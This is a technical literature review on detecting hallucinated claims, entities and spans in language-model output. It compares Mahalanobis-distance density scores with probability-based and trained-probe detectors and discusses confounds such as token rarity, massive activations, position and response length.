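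$$U=\begin{cases}R(u_1,D_{\text{near}}) & \text{if } u_2\le\delta_2 \text{ and } u_1\le\delta_1\\ R(u_1,D) & \text{if } u_2\le\delta_2 \text{ and } u_1>\delta_1\\ \alpha R(u_1,D)+(1-\alpha)R(u_2,D) & \text{if } u_2>\delta_2\end{cases}$$

Take 100 calibration claims, of which 60 have a low SATRMD, and let rank mean the number of calibration claims with a lower score.

- One new claim has a low SATRMD and a moderate CCP uncertainty that exceeds 20 of those 60. Its score is 20.
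- Another has a low SATRMD but a CCP uncertainty above $\delta_1$, higher than 90 of all 100. Its score is 90, because a low distance does not cancel a strong warning from CCP.
- A third has a high SATRMD. It ranks 40th on CCP and 95th on SATRMD. With $\alpha=0.6$, its score is $0.6\times40+0.4\times95=62$.

CCP alone would have placed the last claim at 40, so the distance moves it well up the list.

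Ranks are useful here because CCP uncertainty lies between 0 and 1, while SATRMD is a regression output with no fixed range. Agnimo and colleagues converted perplexity and MD to percentiles for the same reason. The regression version learns a fixed weight for CCP alongside the distance features, so unlike HUQ, it cannot leave out the distances for some claims.

### Why a weak score can improve a stronger one

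A weak distance score can help alongside CCP if the two miss different false claims. When a model is confident in a false claim, it gives the alternatives little probability, so CCP indicates low uncertainty. A distance score can still flag the claim if the hidden states behind it are unusual.

A simple model shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose that each score follows a Gaussian with the same spread for true and false claims, and that the average for false claims is $d$ standard deviations higher. AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. CCP's AUROC of 0.716 corresponds to $d=0.81$, and SATRMD's 0.647 corresponds to $d=0.53$. If the two scores are independent among true claims and among false claims, the best weighted sum has

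$$d=\sqrt{0.81^2+0.53^2}\approx0.97$$

This gives an AUROC of about 0.75, which is almost exactly what HUQ achieved.

The benefit shrinks as the scores become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, the best combination reaches only 0.73, and at a correlation of about 0.66, SATRMD adds nothing to CCP. The observed results suggest that the two scores had little in common apart from their relation to the truth. Real scores are not Gaussian, and HUQ is not a weighted sum, so the close match may be partly due to chance.

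### How much can one test support?

The most credible finding is that combining distances with CCP works better than CCP alone on biographies from this model, since both ways of combining them beat CCP on both measures. The whole-response results are consistent with this, as adding MSP to SATRMD usually helped there too.

The size of the gain is much less certain. HUQ's AUROC is 0.034 above CCP's, and SATRMD's is 0.027 above that of maximum claim probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues give no error margins, but Fadeeva and colleagues report ±0.03 for CCP on their 3,824 Mistral claims. Comparing two scores on the same claims is more precise than measuring each separately, but claims from the same biography share a subject, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent claims would. The test doesn't show whether HUQ or the regression is better, because HUQ had the higher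 AUROC and the regression had the higher PR-AUC.

Training may also explain part of the gain. Unlike CCP, SATRMD and both combinations learn from labelled examples. A regression can exploit anything that correlates with errors, including a claim's position in the text. Fadeeva and colleagues found that the share of supported claims fell as Vicuna's biographies went on. A useful control would combine CCP with only the claim's position, using the same training data. If that brought the same improvement, the distances might mostly reflect how far into the text a claim appears.

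The test provides little evidence about which tokens or layers to use. It includes no single-layer distance, no maximum over a claim's tokens, and no version that leaves out shared or function words. It also covers only one kind of text, and the separate test on unfamiliar tasks scored whole responses.

### Trained classifiers for claims

Later evidence suggests that density is no better than a probe at using hidden states to score claims, despite SAPLMA's chance-level result. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested SAPLMA on biographies from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, with up to 3,300 prompts for training data. SAPLMA had a PR-AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for CCP and 0.29 for random scores. The two tests used different model versions and data, but SAPLMA's earlier failure probably reflects how it was trained more than a lack of information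 in the hidden states.

Shelmanov and colleagues also introduced uncertainty heads, small transformers trained to predict whether a claim is false without changing the language model. For each token, a head receives the attention weights on a few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. It marks which tokens belong to the claim, processes the text, and averages its outputs over the marked tokens. This handles non-adjacent tokens much as averaging distances does, but the head can learn what information to include in the average. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the running time, not counting claim extraction.

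The method reached a PR-AUC of 0.66 on biographies, well above the scores for SAPLMA and CCP. When trained only on biographies, it also did better than CCP on claims about other subjects.

| Subject | Random | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
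| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

*PR-AUC on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2.*

On validation biographies, a head using attention weights and probabilities had a PR-AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for a head using only hidden states and 0.59 for one using all three. Heads with hidden states began to overfit within one to three passes through the training data, whereas attention-based heads could go more than ten without overfitting. Shelmanov and colleagues suspect that hidden states contain too much information about the subject matter. That would also be a problem for density detectors, because a new text's distance from biographies of scientists may mostly reflect a difference in topic.

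*Gaokerena* (2026) applies the uncertainty-head method to a Persian medical model. During training, every token in a false claim gets one label, every token in a supported claim gets another, and words outside claims are ignored.

### Probes for names, dates and citations

Scoring entities avoids much of the mapping problem. An entity, such as a name, date or citation, is a run of adjacent tokens, so a detector can score it as soon as the model writes it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes to do this. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B uses one layer, about 95% of the way through the network, and estimates the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

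Training also puts increasing weight on the highest-scoring token. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so a rule that expects every token to score high would train the probe to flag correct tokens. A density detector could likewise score each entity by its highest-scoring token. This would cause far fewer false alarms than taking the maximum over a long text, because most entities have only a few tokens.

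| Score, Llama 3.1 8B | General long answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.651 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.742 | 0.665 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Probe with small trainable changes to the model | 0.894 | 0.896 |

*AUROC for fabricated entities.*

The linear probe did almost equally well with Llama 3.3 70B, scoring 0.867 and 0.873, so this result is not limited to small models. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the probe caught only 59% of the fabricated entities in the smaller model's general answers.

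These figures depend on automatic labels from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These labelling errors can lower the measured accuracy of even a good detector.

The entity approach also handles some errors poorly. In the Curie sentence, "Paris" is a real city, and the mistake is saying that Curie died there. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their labelling system sometimes marks a longer phrase when no single name is wrong. A claim-level detector can treat "Marie Curie died in Paris" as one unit, but this requires extracting and mapping the claim first.

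### Which detectors use density?

| Detector | Unit | Input | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATRMD | Claim | Per-token distances from all layers | Density, with a trained regression |
| SAPLMA | Claim | Hidden states from one layer | Trained classifier |
| Uncertainty head | Claim | Attention weights and token probabilities | Trained classifier |
| Entity probe | Entity | Hidden states from one late layer | Trained classifier |
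| CCP | Claim | Token probabilities | Neither |

Other recent methods are closer to density scoring, but they score whole texts. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures the distance between the distributions of the prompt's and the response's hidden states, using labelled data to choose which attention heads to include. *D-Score* (2026) estimates how many dimensions a text's hidden states occupy at one layer, without training a classifier. Either method could in principle score the tokens of one claim, but a claim may have only five or six tokens, which is very few for estimating a distribution.

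A fair comparison of density and trained classifiers would score the same claims and use the same training labels. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 20,751 labelled claims from four models in four languages, offers suitable data. It avoids language-model mapping by cutting each response at function words and punctuation. This rule would divide the Curie sentence into "Marie Curie", "was born", "in Warsaw", "and died" and "in Paris". The pieces are continuous and don't overlap, but "in Paris" makes no claim without the words before it. Scoring hidden states may work better here than scoring the words alone, because the state at "Paris" can include information from "died".

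Cutting the responses into claims takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate them. Dentan and colleagues estimate that extracting claims with a language model takes at least as long as generating the text, which would be far longer than computing the distances. CCP had the best AUROC on MUCH, 0.772, but took 124% of the generation time. Plain token probabilities reached 0.732 and took almost no extra time. If distances added as much to those probabilities as they did to CCP on Mistral, the combination would roughly match CCP in far less time. The published MUCH files include token scores but no hidden states, so checking this would require running the four models over the responses again.

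## Can per-token distances locate a hallucinated span?

Searches of the literature found no experiment that compares per-token MD or RMD with human-marked spans, so extending the results for responses and claims to spans is still guesswork. Indirect evidence comes from other detectors. Token probabilities often show where a hallucinated span starts but carry little information about the rest of it. Classifiers trained on hidden states did well in some span experiments and barely beat chance in others.

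### From token scores to spans

A claim-level detector scores a claim that another model has already extracted, such as "Marie Curie died in Paris". A span-level detector must find where the faulty text begins and ends. This avoids having to match claims to words, but each span must consist of adjacent tokens.

The simplest procedure flags every token whose score exceeds a threshold, then joins adjacent flagged tokens into spans. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines spans this way for a trained detector. The threshold usually comes from labelled data. For example, *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) sets aside 1,000 annotated responses to tune it. *Ask a Local* (2025) instead selects words that score a set number of standard deviations above the average for the same answer. This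 threshold adapts to answers that score high throughout, but it can miss errors when most of an answer is hallucinated, because the hallucinated words raise the average.

Thresholding alone often breaks a span into fragments, because scores jump from one token to the next. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, therefore smooth the scores first. They consider every possible sequence of labels $z_1,\dots,z_n$, where 1 means hallucinated and 0 means correct, and give each sequence the weight

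$$W(z)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\phi_t(z_t)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n-1}\rho(z_t,z_{t+1})$$

If token $t$ has score $s_t$, then $\phi_t(1)=s_t$ and $\phi_t(0)=1-s_t$. The factor $\rho$ equals $p$ when neighbouring labels agree and $1-p$ when they differ, so a high $p$ favours long runs of the same label. A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight from label sequences in which that token is labelled hallucinated.

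The example sentence "Curie died on 12 May 1936 in Passy, France" has ten tokens. The place is right, but she died on 4 July 1934, so the hallucinated span is "12 May 1936". The scores below are invented, and $p$ is 0.8.

| Token | Hallucinated? | Score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | no | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| died | no | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| on | no | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 12 | yes | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| May | yes | 0.4 | 0.71 |
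| 1936 | yes | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| in | no | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Passy | no | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| , | no | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| France | no | 0.2 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the original scores give three separate spans, "12", "1936" and "Passy", while the smoothed scores give exactly "12 May 1936". Each change of label divides a sequence's weight by four compared with keeping the same label. Smoothing therefore flags "May" despite its slightly low score, because treating it as correct would require two extra changes, and it leaves "Passy" unflagged because flagging it on its own would also require two.

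Smoothing can also introduce errors, as in an example from Furumai and colleagues where it merged nearby hallucinated passages into one wider span. Using it with MD would also require converting the distances to scores between 0 and 1. A logistic regression on labelled tokens could do this, but the method would then need labelled errors as well as a reference set.

A span detector's score depends on how strictly the metric treats span boundaries. *HalluPeer* (2026) uses three versions of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Token F1 counts individual tokens, exact-match F1 requires both ends of a span to match, and overlap F1 accepts any overlap. In the Curie example, the unsmoothed spans have a token F1 of 0.67, an exact-match F1 of 0 and an overlap F1 of 0.8.

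### Hallucinated spans in RAGTruth

Much of the evidence on spans comes from RAGTruth, where two people labelled each response. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina et al., 2025) reports that the two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% at the span level. Since people disagree about span boundaries, a detector can't be expected to match them perfectly.

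*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) counted 13,277 hallucinated spans in 17,790 RAGTruth responses. The spans have a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4, with each whole word counted as one token.

| Span length | Share of spans |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 10.5% |
| 2–5 tokens | 40.6% |
| 6–20 tokens | 39.8% |
| More than 20 tokens | 9.2% |

The chance that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word was hallucinated and 0.006 if it was correct. Neighbouring words should therefore help a detector, and Itkin's results support this. A recurrent network that read features of the text in order had an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.791 when Itkin shuffled the words and 0.765 for a similar-sized network that judged each word separately.

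These figures also suggest that the smoothing formula might locate the ends of spans more accurately with a separate value of $p$ for each label. Furumai and colleagues use $p=0.993$ for both labels in their token-level tests. That is close to the persistence of correct text, but for hallucinated text it implies an average run of about 143 tokens instead of about 10.

Hallucinated words are also rare, making up about 5.6% of RAGTruth, so a detector can rank words fairly well and still flag mostly correct ones. Suppose its scores for correct and hallucinated words follow Gaussians of equal spread, with an AUROC of 0.80. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of correct words would catch about 32% of hallucinated words, but only 28% of the flagged words would be hallucinated. Itkin's network ranked words well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its span-level F1 was only 0.394. Accuracy is even less informative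 than AUROC. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), trained detectors labelled 95% to 96% of tokens correctly on another benchmark, but their best F1 was 0.35.

### The first hallucinated token

Token probabilities detect the start of a hallucinated span much better than the rest of it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recovered the next-token probabilities for RAGTruth responses from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They grouped hallucinated tokens by position in the span and compared each group with non-hallucinated tokens.

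For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy and perplexity reached AUROCs near 0.8 on all four models. For later tokens, no probability-based signal scored much above 0.5. The pattern held whether the span was the first, second or a later one in its response. But how well the first token could be detected varied widely between responses, so the average overstates how reliable the signal is.

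A likely explanation is that the model is uncertain when it starts an error but not while completing it. After "Curie died at the", for example, it might spread probability over several institutions and give "Pasteur" only 0.2. Once "Pasteur" is in the text, "Institute" may have a probability of 0.95, even though she didn't die there, because that probability measures how well "Institute" fits the preceding text, which now includes the mistake.

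Finding only the first token leaves most of the span unmarked. Hallucinated spans average 9.4 words, so first words make up about 11% of all hallucinated words. A score with an AUROC of 0.80 on first words and 0.52 on the rest has an AUROC of only about 0.55 over all hallucinated words. A detector that flagged every first word and nothing else would have a word-level F1 of 0.19.

One remedy is to carry uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, Focus, in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* Focus adds to each keyword's uncertainty a weighted average of the scores of earlier tokens, with more weight on tokens that receive more attention. On biographies written by ChatGPT, with Llama 3 8B supplying the probabilities, Focus had an AUROC of 0.78 for hallucinated entities, compared with 0.57 for entropy. Focus also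 ignores words that aren't keywords and adjusts for word frequency, so carrying scores forward may explain only part of the gain.

### What this predicts for distances

If MD mainly reflects the model's uncertainty about the next token, it should peak near the start of a hallucinated span and then fall. The peak would probably come one token early. In "Curie died on 12 May 1936", uncertainty about the day would affect the hidden state at "on". A detector that assigns each distance to its own token could therefore flag the correct token "on" and miss "12".

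MD might instead respond to the error itself. In that case, the states at "May" and "1936" could stay unusual because attention gives them access to the wrong day. But the states at "in" and "Passy" have that access too, so the distance could remain high after the span ends and lead the detector to mark correct text as hallucinated.

Both patterns would make the end of a span hard to find. Smoothing could extend a flag from the start of a span to later tokens, but if the distances at those tokens are uninformative, the predicted length depends on the choice of $p$ instead of the text.

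MD may not peak at the start of every span, either. In a marked span such as "born in 2002", only the year may be wrong, so MD might peak on a later token.

### Hidden-state classifiers trained on span labels

Snel and Oh suggested that hidden states might carry more information than probabilities do. Two hidden-state detectors from 2026 provide some evidence for this, but both are classifiers trained on labelled hallucinations. The features a classifier learns to find in hidden states may not be the ones that make a state lie far from a reference mean.

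CORTEX checks answers against retrieved documents. It gives an open-weight model the question and finished answer twice, once with the documents and once without, then subtracts the final-layer hidden states for each answer token. The difference should be larger for supported tokens than for hallucinated ones. Because a token may also depend on the documents indirectly, through earlier parts of the answer, CORTEX computes a second set of features by subtracting the attention-weighted average change at earlier tokens from each token's own change. A small neural network then scores each token from both sets.

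Furumai and colleagues trained and tested it on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, with 900 answers in the test set. They report average precision (AP), which is nearly the same as PR-AUC. RAGLens, one of the methods they compare it with, is a classifier that uses a small selection of the features that a separate network extracts from hidden states.

| Method | AP, unsmoothed | AP, smoothed | AUROC, unsmoothed | AUROC, smoothed |
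|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability | 0.048 | – | 0.468 | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.389 | 0.491 | 0.888 | 0.923 |
| RAGLens | 0.427 | 0.519 | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| CORTEX | 0.518 | 0.569 | 0.910 | 0.927 |

*Token-level results with Llama 3.1 8B, using $p=0.993$ for smoothing.*

CORTEX had the highest AP with and without smoothing, and the pattern was similar with Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. But smoothing alone raised SAPLMA's AP by 0.10 and almost eliminated the differences in AUROC, so smoothing per-token distances might help too. AP and AUROC don't measure how accurately CORTEX finds where a span begins and ends.

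The results show that final-layer states can help a trained classifier find hallucinated tokens, but Furumai and colleagues did not compare CORTEX across layers. Replacing its classifier with MD might not work. If hallucinated tokens change less when the documents are added, their differences may be close to zero. Depending on where the reference mean lies, MD could then be low for these tokens, making them look ordinary.

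In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) address span boundaries more directly by training classifiers to label each token as the first in a hallucinated span, a later token in one, or outside any span. The classifiers used activations from five attention blocks and five feed-forward blocks, chosen because their average activations for correct and hallucinated text differed most in direction.

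The simplest classifier judged each token separately. It detected first tokens better than later ones in answers by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Tokens to detect | AUROC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC of random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in a span | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| Later in a span | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |

This resembles the pattern that Snel and Oh found with probabilities, although here the later tokens remained clearly detectable. The data and comparison groups differ, so we can't tell from the two sets of AUROCs how much hidden states add. Attention also carries signs of a span's start. The method in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) had a PR-AUC of 0.371 for first tokens on the same answers, slightly higher than the 0.362 of Gupta and Buscaldi's largest classifier.

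The experiment gives little guidance on which layers to score. When Gupta and Buscaldi replaced the selected blocks with a random set, the simplest classifier's PR-AUC for first tokens rose from 0.330 to 0.380, while its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. They tried only one random set, so neither choice is clearly better.

They also tested whether one model's hidden states could reveal errors in another model's text. With SmolLM2 reading answers by Mistral 7B, the best PR-AUC for first tokens was 0.242, compared with 0.221 using Mistral's own states. This is weak evidence that an outside model does better, because the test set had only 57 first tokens and the simplest classifier scored higher with Mistral's own states (0.172, compared with 0.130). This experiment and CORTEX do show that the hidden states need not come from the model that wrote the text. If the same is true of distances, users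 could check text from models whose weights they cannot download.

### Why do the trained classifiers disagree?

Itkin's results cast doubt on how well hidden states reveal hallucinated words in RAGTruth. Itkin trained linear probes on states from four layers of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, testing each model on its own responses. The probes' AUROCs were only 0.543 and 0.574, and a recurrent network using the same states reached 0.637 and 0.631. When Itkin tested all 32 layers of Llama 2 separately on a smaller sample, the best linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.527, even though Itkin used the test results to choose the layer.

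By contrast, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.888 in the CORTEX experiments. One difference is that Furumai and colleagues used only question answering. Question answering was the easiest task for Itkin's text-based detector, which had an AUROC of 0.887 on it and 0.760 on summaries.

The CORTEX experiments also combined answers from several models with different hallucination rates. A classifier could therefore gain accuracy by recognising the style of a model that often hallucinates, without finding the errors. Itkin avoided this problem by testing one model at a time, and found elsewhere that signals from an outside language model partly reflect the writer's style. Testing the CORTEX classifiers separately on each model's answers would show how much style contributes to their accuracy. A density detector needs the same check, because an unfamiliar style can also raise distances.

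### The missing test

Some experiments come close to testing per-token distances on spans. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures each token's MD from correct and incorrect predictions, but it uses geometric features instead of raw hidden states and combines the distances into one score per response. The mean-pooled distances that Agnimo and colleagues tested on RAGTruth can't locate a span. Yeh and colleagues mention density methods but tested only scores derived from token probabilities.

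RAGTruth contains enough text for a direct test. For each model, it has about 2,500 training responses averaging about 130 words, or roughly 325,000 words, which is far more than an invertible per-token covariance matrix requires. Because the dataset labels hallucinated spans, the reference set could also include correct words from partly wrong responses. The hidden states of words after an error may be affected by it, so the test should also be run with a reference set drawn only from error-free responses.

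The most informative evaluation would report separate AUROCs for the token before a span, the first token in it, later tokens in it and the tokens just after it. If Mahalanobis distance peaks only at the token before the span and the first token, that would suggest it reflects the model's uncertainty as the span begins. If it stays high after the span ends, that would suggest it responds to the error remaining in the context. A simple threshold could find both ends of the span only if the distance rises at the start and falls at the end.

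## What else makes a token look unusual?

A correct token can lie far from the reference mean because the reference set contains few tokens like it. This can happen with rare names, formatting marks, the end of a long answer, or text from a new task. In some models, a few punctuation marks also have hidden states with extremely large values. Background subtraction is the only possible remedy that has improved per-token scores on generated text, but only on some datasets.

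### Rarity alone raises the distance

Suppose one kind of token, such as numerals, makes up a share $p$ of the reference set, and its hidden states differ from all the others by a fixed shift. Let $D^2$ be the squared length of that shift after whitening by the scatter within each group. As in the earlier model of wrong responses in the reference set, the shift moves the fitted mean and widens the fitted covariance. It raises a numeral's MD by about

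$$\frac{(1-p)^2D^2}{1+p(1-p)D^2}$$

| Share of reference tokens | Added MD for $D^2=400$ | Upper limit, however large the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 79 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 285 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 385 | 9,999 |

With 4,096 dimensions, MD has a standard deviation of about 91. The same shift therefore raises the MD of a common kind of token by a tenth of a standard deviation and that of a very rare kind by more than four standard deviations, whether or not the token is true.

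Keeping only correct responses in the reference set could make this worse. If a model often gets obscure people wrong, the filter removes many of their names, so correct mentions of those people look even rarer.

### Rare words and names

Rare words differ from common ones before the first layer, in their embeddings, the vectors that represent vocabulary items at the input. Training starts with random embeddings and adjusts them. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that rare words' embeddings stayed correlated with their random starting values, probably because they received too few updates to remove the correlation. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so some of this randomness may survive into later layers. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that rare words' embeddings in BERT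 also lie farther from the origin and from their neighbours than those of common words.

At the final layer, a state's distance from the center may reflect how specific the model's prediction is. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) compared the word distribution predicted from each Llama 2 state with that of a central state. The squared distance between the two states grew roughly in line with the difference between their predictions. A state should therefore lie farther from the center when the model confidently predicts a rare name than when many common words could come next. This result is for ordinary distance, but if it also holds for MD, a final-layer detector might give its highest scores where the model's prediction is most specific rather than where the model is most uncertain.

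A few coordinates carry part of this frequency information. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied final-layer coordinates that have extreme values on most inputs. Llama 3 8B has 12 of them. Setting them to zero lowered its next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 8,034 to 12,030, which suggests that they push the model towards common words. In Gemma 9B, removing the equivalent coordinates changed almost nothing. MD subtracts the mean, so a constant extreme value doesn't affect it, but values that vary with the next word's frequency do.

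The evidence on frequency is mixed. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) took ten occurrences each of 39,621 words and found that BERT's hidden states for common words covered a larger region than those for rare words. The size of the region had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. An unusual use of a common word might therefore also get a large distance, although the reference set will contain many other uses of that word.

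Rare words should most distort the maximum score and any span detector that applies a threshold to single tokens. In "Curie died on 12 May 1936 in Passy", the place is right but the name is rare, so "Passy" could easily score higher than the wrong date. Models may also make more mistakes about obscure names, so a detector could do well on a benchmark just by flagging rare words. Comparing its scores on true and false names of similar frequency would show whether this is happening.

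### Massive activations and punctuation

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few hidden-state values thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2. These values always appear in the same two coordinates and only at certain tokens:

| Model | Tokens with massive activations |
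|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | The first token of the text |
| Llama 2 7B | The first token and the first full stop or line break |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 2 70B | The first token, various punctuation marks, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 7B, they appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, so they affect the middle layers, where ATMD usually works best.

The values carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero made the model useless. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3 4B, the whole hidden state at such a token keeps nearly the same direction and length whatever the input, so a distance measured there can hardly reflect whether the text is true.

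The shift is so large that the added MD is close to the upper limit in the first table. If such tokens make up one in 1,000 reference tokens, each scores about 999 too high, or 11 standard deviations. If the reference set contains none, the added MD has no upper limit. For example, a value of 2,500 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 would add 25 million, and the maximum score would then always come from the same harmless token.

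Scoring only generated tokens avoids much of the problem, because the first token is in the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or line break is usually in the prompt too. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models used to test ATMD, also has its largest hidden-state norm at the first token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found that no other token had a norm above 38 at layer 24, so massive activations probably had little effect on ATMD's results for this model. The risk is greater with Mistral 7B, where generated punctuation can have massive activations. BERT-like encoders have no such high-norm tokens, according to *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025), so the early tests of MD on encoders could not have revealed the problem.

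Punctuation can also distort last-token scores even when there are no massive activations. A complete answer usually ends with a full stop or an end-of-text marker, while one cut off by a length limit ends mid-sentence. In Agnimo and colleagues' experiments, 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's LongWiki responses reached the 256-token limit. A last-token detector fitted to complete answers might flag all of these because of where they stop.

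Bullet points and headings also look unusual if the reference set is plain prose. They recur throughout an answer, so they can raise its average score as well as its maximum.

### Position in the text

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the effect of position by splitting each hidden state into four parts. For token $t$ of text $c$,

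$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\text{pos}_t+\text{ctx}_c+\text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average deviation at position $t$ across all texts, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation of text $c$ across all positions, and the residual is what remains.

The size of the position part, relative to the whole deviation from $\mu$, was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position at the input, whereas Llama 2 uses position only when computing attention. A small position part can still affect MD, which magnifies directions with little other variation. In Llama 2, the position part lies in only about nine directions.

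Position matters most when an answer is longer than the reference responses. Suppose all the reference responses have the same length, and hidden states drift steadily along one direction with position. In the reference set, this direction adds 1 to MD on average and 3 at either end of a response. At the end of an answer twice as long, it adds 27. That is small compared with MD's standard deviation of 91, but all the late tokens share the drift, so averaging does not cancel it. Position may therefore distort ATMD more than it distorts the maximum.

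### A change of task

A new task mainly changes the context part, $\text{ctx}_c$, which tends to be similar for texts on the same topic. Song and Zhong found that for Llama 2 on web text, context parts had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 within a cluster and 0.17 across clusters. Because the context part is the same at every position, a new task shifts all of a response's tokens together. Mean-pooled scores are most sensitive to this kind of shift.

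If every test response comes from the same new task, the shift raises some scores more than others, because some responses happen to deviate in the same direction as the shift and others in the opposite direction. This adds noise to the ranking. With 4,096 dimensions, a shift of squared length 2,000 raises the average MD by 2,000 and its standard deviation from 91 to 127, which makes the difference between right and wrong answers harder to see. With a mixture of tasks, the detector may mostly rank responses by how unfamiliar their task is. Either effect could have contributed to the losses that Vazhentsev and colleagues found on tasks outside the training data.

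### Response length

Agnimo and colleagues tested how well response length alone predicts hallucinations. On RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty scores. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. When they compared responses only within five length groups, the AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

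With the same control for length, the probability-based scores MSP and CCP remained informative in every length group for Mistral 7B, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but fell to near or below chance for both Llama 2 models. Some of their apparent success on RAGTruth therefore came from length. Agnimo and colleagues caution that grouping by length does not isolate its causal effect. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, question answering and descriptions of structured data, so length may partly reflect the type of task.

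They do not discuss the density detectors' results within length groups. Over all responses, mean-pooled MD had an AUROC of 0.23 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 13B. Reversing the ranking gives 0.77, close to the 0.75 for token count, which is consistent with MD mainly measuring how short a response was. But on NonExistentRefusal with the same model, token count had an AUROC of 0.87, so a pure measure of shortness would have scored about 0.13, and MD scored 0.60. Length may explain much of the reversed ranking on RAGTruth, but MD must also respond to something else.

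Response length can affect averaged and maximum scores in opposite ways, depending on where the unusual tokens come from. Suppose each response contains one harmless token whose MD is 1,000 too high. This adds 20 to ATMD in a 50-token response but 2 in a 500-token response, so ATMD makes short responses look more doubtful. The maximum rises by a similar amount at both lengths.

If such tokens appear at a steady rate of one in 200, as rare names might, they add 5 to ATMD on average at any response length. But they make the maximum even more likely to rank long responses as more doubtful.

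### Separating position from content

Errors often become more common as a text goes on, so a score could predict them by tracking position alone. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in image captions, where a hallucination is an object that isn't in the picture. Across six models, an object's position in the caption predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best detector based on internal signals.

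One experiment tested whether the detectors relied on position by editing LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions in two ways and recomputing the scores. The first edit removed all the sentences before the one that mentioned the object, which changed both the object's position and the preceding content. The second started from the original caption and replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image, which changed the content but left the position roughly the same. The experiment used only objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later. The part of the drop after removal that replacement did not reproduce was due to position.

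| Detector | Internal signal | Share of the drop due to position |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word's and the image's hidden states | 20% |
| GLSim | The same, plus similarity to the end of the prompt | 67% |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 93% |
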